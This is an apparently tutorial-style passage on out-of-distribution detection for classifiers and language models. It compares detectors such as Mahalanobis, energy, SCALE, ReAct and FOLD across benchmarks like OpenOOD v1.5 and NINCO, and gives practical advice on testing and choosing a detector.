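Barkley and colleagues applied the same label-free Mahalanobis detector to text. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector. They averaged each text's vectors and fitted one mean and covariance to the averages from the ID texts. In the first test, CLINC150, the known texts are requests that a virtual assistant supports, and the unknown texts are requests it doesn't support. In the second, the known texts are film reviews from the SST collection, and the unknown texts come from other sources. The table gives AUROC for the older language model BERT and three sizes of the newer Qwen3.

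| Language model | Assistant requests | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, frozen | 79.1% | 96.5% |
| BERT, best fine-tuned version | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 86.7% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 90.3% | 95.1% |

The larger models clearly helped with the assistant requests, where known and unknown texts are similar in style. On film reviews, frozen BERT did slightly better than every version of Qwen3, so a newer language model doesn't always improve detection. Fine-tuning can still be worthwhile. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which fine-tuning LLaMA language models on ID text improved detection.

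To score a request, this detector needs only one of the four resources, training data, and the texts don't have to be labelled. It adds little delay because the language model already computes the vectors when it processes a request. The system can therefore reject an unsupported request before the model starts generating an answer.

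## Testing and choosing a detector

A detector that works well on one classifier can be among the worst on another. Published rankings can shorten the list of candidates, but they can't replace a test on your own classifier and data. A fair comparison has six steps:

1. Collect OOD data from at least two sources that the system might really encounter. Include some that resemble the known classes, and remove any images that show a known class.
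2. Divide the OOD data by class or by source, with one part for choosing settings and another for the final test. A method that trains on outliers needs a third part.
3. Divide the held-out ID data into a part for settings and thresholds and a part for the final test.
4. Include softmax confidence and the energy score, which cost almost nothing. A more complicated detector has to beat both.
5. Give every detector the same classifier and the same data for choosing settings.
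6. Run the final test once, and record the results for each OOD dataset separately, along with accuracy, scoring time and memory.

Dividing the OOD data at random would put the same classes, such as foxes, in every part. A network trained on foxes as outliers would then only have to recognise foxes again.

### The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built this separation into OpenOOD v1.5, which supports 40 methods. In the first version, some classes appeared both as training outliers and in the test data, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. To get clean outliers for the CIFAR networks, they took the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes, leaving 597. On ImageNet-1K, they used 5,000 of the 50,000 ID images to choose settings and the other 45,000 for the test.

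The table shows the best AUROC that any method of each type reached.

| Known classes | OOD data | Best training-free | Best training-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 90.6% (nearest neighbours) | 94.8% (Outlier Exposure) |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 93.5% (ViM) | 96.7% (LogitNorm) |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 81.1% (largest logit) | 88.3% (Outlier Exposure) |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 82.9% (relative Mahalanobis) | 88.4% (rotation prediction) |
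| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.7% (temperature scaling) | 84.8% (Outlier Exposure) |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 93.9% (ASH) | 94.5% (NPOS) |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 78.2% (ASH) | 76.5% (rotation prediction) |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 95.7% (ASH) | 92.2% (CIDER, which trains compact classes) |

No method wins overall, since six training-free and five training-based methods each lead somewhere in the table. Training-based methods are ahead by three to seven points on the CIFAR datasets and behind by two to four points on ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training-free detectors are more effective at large scale. However, the best training-based methods are still slightly ahead on ImageNet-200, and the ImageNet-1K results include no method that trains on outliers.

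The table also makes both types look better than they would in practice, because it reports the detectors that turned out to score best. A user has to choose a detector before seeing the scores, and someone who chose ASH for its ImageNet results would do badly on CIFAR-10.

Some small leads may also be due to chance. The researchers trained each CIFAR and ImageNet-200 network three times. On far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, AUROC had a standard deviation of 2.6 points for ASH but less than 0.1 for LogitNorm. The ImageNet-1K results come from only one network per method, so they have no standard deviation.

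The main tests use only clean ID images. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the ID data included blurred, redrawn and newly collected pictures of the known classes. On ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most detectors lost more than ten points. Many of the extra false alarms would be bad photographs of known classes, such as dogs. Some of them would withhold a wrong answer, since the classifier labels only 54% of the combined ID images correctly. But if the camera or scanner may change, the ID test data should include such images.

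### Twenty-one detectors on 56 networks

The reputation of most training-free detectors rests on tests with one standard ResNet-50. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger tested how much the choice of model matters. They ran 21 training-free detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet-1K but with different recipes. The recipes included heavy image alteration, self-supervised learning, training on adversarial images and several modern combinations designed for high accuracy. The eight OOD datasets were the five from OpenOOD v1.5, two sets of small greyscale images (digits and clothing) and a set of synthetic images.

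The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained.

| Factor | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Kind of OOD data | 34.2% |
| Pairing of network and detector | 21.1% |
| Network alone | 9.7% |
| Detector alone | 7.1% |
| Other combinations of factors | 17.4% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% |

An extreme case shows the effect of pairing a detector with a network. Suppose detector A reaches 90% on network 1 and 70% on network 2, while detector B does the reverse. Both detectors average 80%, and so do both networks, so neither the detector nor the network explains any of the variation alone. Yet the right pairing scores 20 points higher than the wrong one. In the real data, pairing explained three times as much of the variation as the choice of detector. Leaving out the near-OOD images, on which most detectors struggle, raised pairing's share to about a third.

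Classification accuracy was a poor guide to detection performance. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard network, and then declined slightly. A network trained with AugMix had an accuracy of 77.6% and an average AUROC of 89.7% over all detectors and OOD datasets. A newer training recipe from the TorchVision library raised accuracy to 80.9%, but the average AUROC was only 74.3%.

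That recipe includes MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Both make the feature vectors shorter and less varied, and the full recipe also sets far more of the activations close to zero. These changes weaken a pattern in the activations that ReAct depends on. ReAct's FPR95 on iNaturalist was 16.8% with the standard network, 40.5% with MixUp, 58.5% with CutMix and 88.6% with the full recipe. The study uses OpenOOD's code, so these figures are presumably the reversed FPR95. The researchers retuned the settings for each network, so a badly chosen clipping limit is unlikely to be the reason for the increase.

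SCALE had the best average rank, 5.2 out of 21, but its results varied widely between networks. Gram matrices had an average rank of 6.5 and were much steadier, losing only 1.7 points of AUROC on average compared with the standard network. Nearest neighbours and the relative Mahalanobis score were also comparatively steady. A smaller test with four vision transformers showed the same pattern.

Gram matrices did surprisingly well, given that they were near the bottom in OpenOOD v1.5. Krumpl and colleagues used a different version of the code, which follows the original method. They also tested on digits and synthetic images, which the earlier layers of a network may separate more easily. The low OpenOOD figures are therefore weak evidence against the method.

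Training data may be more useful for protecting a detector against an unusual network than for getting the highest score on a standard one. On ImageNet with the standard ResNet-50, the scores that ignore the training set did best. Across many networks, however, several of the steadier detectors use training data, in the form of stored features, class means or normal ranges. Training data is not the only protection, since GEN, which uses only the network's outputs, also lost very little on the more accurate networks.

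### Known classes hidden in the OOD data

A test is misleading if its OOD images show known classes. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K, ignoring the unclear ones.

| OOD dataset | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
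| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole category overlaps, as with "hayfield" in Places and the ImageNet class "hay". In other cases an image contains a known object, such as a zebra in the texture category "striped". A better network can then get a worse result. In one image of an almost empty desert road, a vision transformer recognised a roadside pole, which is an ImageNet class, and its confident answer counted as a detection error. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole, and its low confidence counted as a correct OOD detection.

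The contamination also limits what a perfect detector could score. If a share $c$ of the OOD images show known classes and score like other ID images, the highest possible AUROC is

$$(1-c) \times 100\% + c \times 50\%$$

For SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5, this is 79%. On Places, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of images with known classes would have an FPR95 of about 57%. OPNP's FPR95 on Places is lower, at 30%, because it flagged roughly half of the images that show known classes as OOD.

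In a test with a vision transformer, removing the contaminated images lowered the error rate more for the Mahalanobis score than for softmax confidence. The FPR95 fell by 33.2 versus 25.6 points on Species, and by 26.3 versus 19.6 points on Places. Contaminated tests had therefore understated the benefit of using training data. Contamination may also help explain why the energy score beat Mahalanobis++ on SSB-hard but lost to it on NINCO.

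Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO as a clean alternative, with 5,879 images from 64 classes. They inspected every image and removed any that showed even part of a known object or that they were unsure about. Even on NINCO, many detectors did not consistently beat softmax confidence across networks. A larger hand-checked set, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

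Someone with their own OOD data can start by checking the images that a good detector accepts as in-distribution. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's supposed errors contained a known object. But deleting only those images would favour that detector, so every image in the final test set needs to be checked.

### Choosing settings without OOD data

Zhang and colleagues count tuning on the OOD test data among the erroneous practices in this field. A less obvious problem arises when a detector's creators use OOD samples to choose its settings, even though it supposedly needs none, as with OPNP. Krumpl and colleagues also define training-free detection as working without OOD samples, but they use OOD validation images to search for settings for eight of the 21 detectors. The comparison can still be fair, but a user without such images can't count on the same results.

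Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured what the OOD images are worth. Their detector, FOLD, computes how sharply the energy score curves when the features change. With class probabilities $p_k$ and last-layer weights $w_k$ for each class, this works out as

$$\sum_k p_k \lVert w_k \rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \sum_k p_k w_k \Big\rVert^2$$

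The result is zero when one class has all the probability, and grows as the probability spreads over classes with different weights. High values therefore suggest an OOD input. Before computing this value, FOLD divides the feature vector by $\lVert h(x) \rVert^\alpha$. The best $\alpha$ was close to 1 on CIFAR-10 but about 0.2 on ImageNet, so a user has to tune $\alpha$.

AutoFold, the self-tuning version, makes pseudo-outliers from labelled ID images by deleting the logit of the correct class and computing the score from the others. For instance, an image with the logits 10, 4 and 3 has a softmax confidence of 99.7%. If the first class is correct, deleting its logit leaves 4 and 3, and the confidence drops to 73%. AutoFold tries 100 values of $\alpha$ and keeps the one that best separates the original images from the pseudo-outliers.

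The table shows AUROC averaged over all near-OOD and far-OOD datasets.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit (nothing to tune) | 89.9% | 80.1% | 87.8% | 84.3% |
| FOLD, tuned on OOD images | 92.5% | 81.9% | 88.7% | 85.7% |
| AutoFold | 92.5% | 79.8% | 88.4% | 84.4% |
| FOLD with ReAct, tuned on OOD images | 92.3% | 82.2% | 89.1% | 88.0% |
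| AutoFold with ReAct | 92.3% | 79.4% | 89.0% | 83.9% |

FOLD scored about one point lower on average without OOD images. With ReAct added, the drop was 4.2 points on ImageNet-1K, which put the combination below ReAct alone (87.2%). AutoFold also did slightly worse than the largest logit on CIFAR-100, so automatic tuning doesn't guarantee an improvement.

The trick works only for scores that depend on the logits. Deleting a logit leaves the features unchanged, so a nearest-neighbour detector would give the original and the pseudo-outlier the same score whatever its settings. ReAct, DICE and ITP tune their settings on random noise, which doesn't have this limitation.

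### Whether detectors measure the right thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores can't solve the underlying problem. Feature-based detectors measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and logit-based detectors measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from another distribution, and a classifier trained only on known classes isn't trained to tell the difference.

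In one example, a ResNet-18 was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, with dogs as the unknown class. The training didn't require the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features of cats and dogs overlapped. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

Li and colleagues also tested four ImageNet networks by training a linear classifier on the networks' features for both ID and OOD images, an advantage no real detector has. Even this classifier couldn't clearly separate the two groups on the difficult datasets, so the researchers call the remaining error irreducible.

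Part of the error comes from irrelevant directions in feature space. Keeping only the directions that worked best for a particular OOD dataset raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than ten points on average. But the directions that helped with one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, and one can't tell from ID data alone which directions will matter.

Independent evidence supports their point about uncertainty. Krumpl and colleagues compared OOD images separately with ID images that the networks had classified correctly and incorrectly. The AUROC of softmax confidence was 90.7% for the correctly classified images and 67.7% for the others, so it often confuses a difficult known image with an unknown one. For nearest neighbours the figures were 89.1% and 84.0%, and for Gram matrices 89.7% in both cases. (Softmax confidence is more useful if the reviewer also wants to see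 likely misclassifications. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 84.8%, while Gram matrices were at chance.)

The paper's argument proves less than its title suggests. A linear classifier can miss differences that a nonlinear detector would find, and the last layer can lose information that earlier layers contain, so the error is irreducible only for linear detectors on those features. A network trained on three classes also has much less to learn than one trained on 1,000. Frozen encoders such as DINOv3 didn't learn their features from the user's classes, yet the largest one separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 very well. Li and colleagues hold that larger models and more data don't remove the mismatch. They may be right that scale doesn't guarantee good detection, but an indirect measure can still work well on the inputs a system receives.

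With a few hundred OOD examples, a linear classifier trained to separate in-distribution from OOD features is a useful diagnostic. If it separates them well and the detector doesn't, a different score may help. If both fail, a different network will probably help more. When there are fewer examples than feature dimensions, the classifier needs strong regularisation and a test on held-out images, because it could otherwise separate even random data.

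### Three users

For a user who has only the network's weights, the first detectors to try are softmax confidence and the energy score, with thresholds set on about 1,000 normal inputs collected in use. If the network is a ResNet trained with a standard recipe, the next one to try is SCALE at its usual 85th percentile. SCALE and ReAct need particularly careful testing if the recipe includes MixUp or CutMix, or if the network is a transformer.

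If the detector still accepts inputs that are clearly unlike the known classes, it is worth collecting about 13 normal images per class for a nearest-neighbour detector. If the missed inputs resemble the known classes and those classes have names, it may be worth running CLIP as a second model with a list of similar class names. An FPR95 close to 95% means a score has failed, because a detector that guesses would accept 95% of OOD inputs when it accepts 95% of normal ones. With 1,000 OOD images, each measured FPR95 is uncertain by up to about three points, so a one-point lead is not a good reason to switch detectors.

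If the weights and the training set are both available, one pass over the training data is enough to compare nearest neighbours, the relative Mahalanobis score and Mahalanobis++ with the energy score and SCALE. Gram matrices are worth adding if the network was trained in an unusual way. The linear classifier then helps to decide what to try next. Suppose the best detector has an AUROC of 80%. If the linear classifier reaches 96%, the features contain much more information than the detector uses, and a combined score such as ViM or ActSub is worth trying. If it reaches only 82%, features from a large frozen encoder are more promising.

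If every distance score does worse than softmax confidence on the kind of OOD input that matters most, using the training data has not helped. The user should then keep softmax confidence, the simpler score, even if the distance scores do better on textures or noise.

**Outliers and a training budget.** Here too, the training-free scores come first because they show how much room there is for improvement. The next step that takes the least compute is to fine-tune a copy of the classifier with Outlier Exposure, holding out some outlier classes and one whole source of OOD images for testing. Suppose FPR95 falls from 50% to 10% on the held-out classes but only from 50% to 48% on the held-out source. The network has then mostly learned to recognise the source of its training outliers, and more images from that source are unlikely to help.

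Training from scratch or generating outliers with a diffusion model is easier to justify if the gain also appears on the separate source and in several training runs. Fine-tuning has failed if near-OOD detection gets worse or if the classifier loses more correct answers than the detector gains. With 100 OOD inputs among 10,000, as before, a one-point drop in accuracy on the other 9,900 means 99 more misclassifications. If the detector catches 40 more OOD inputs, retraining is worthwhile only if a missed OOD input does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as an ordinary misclassification.
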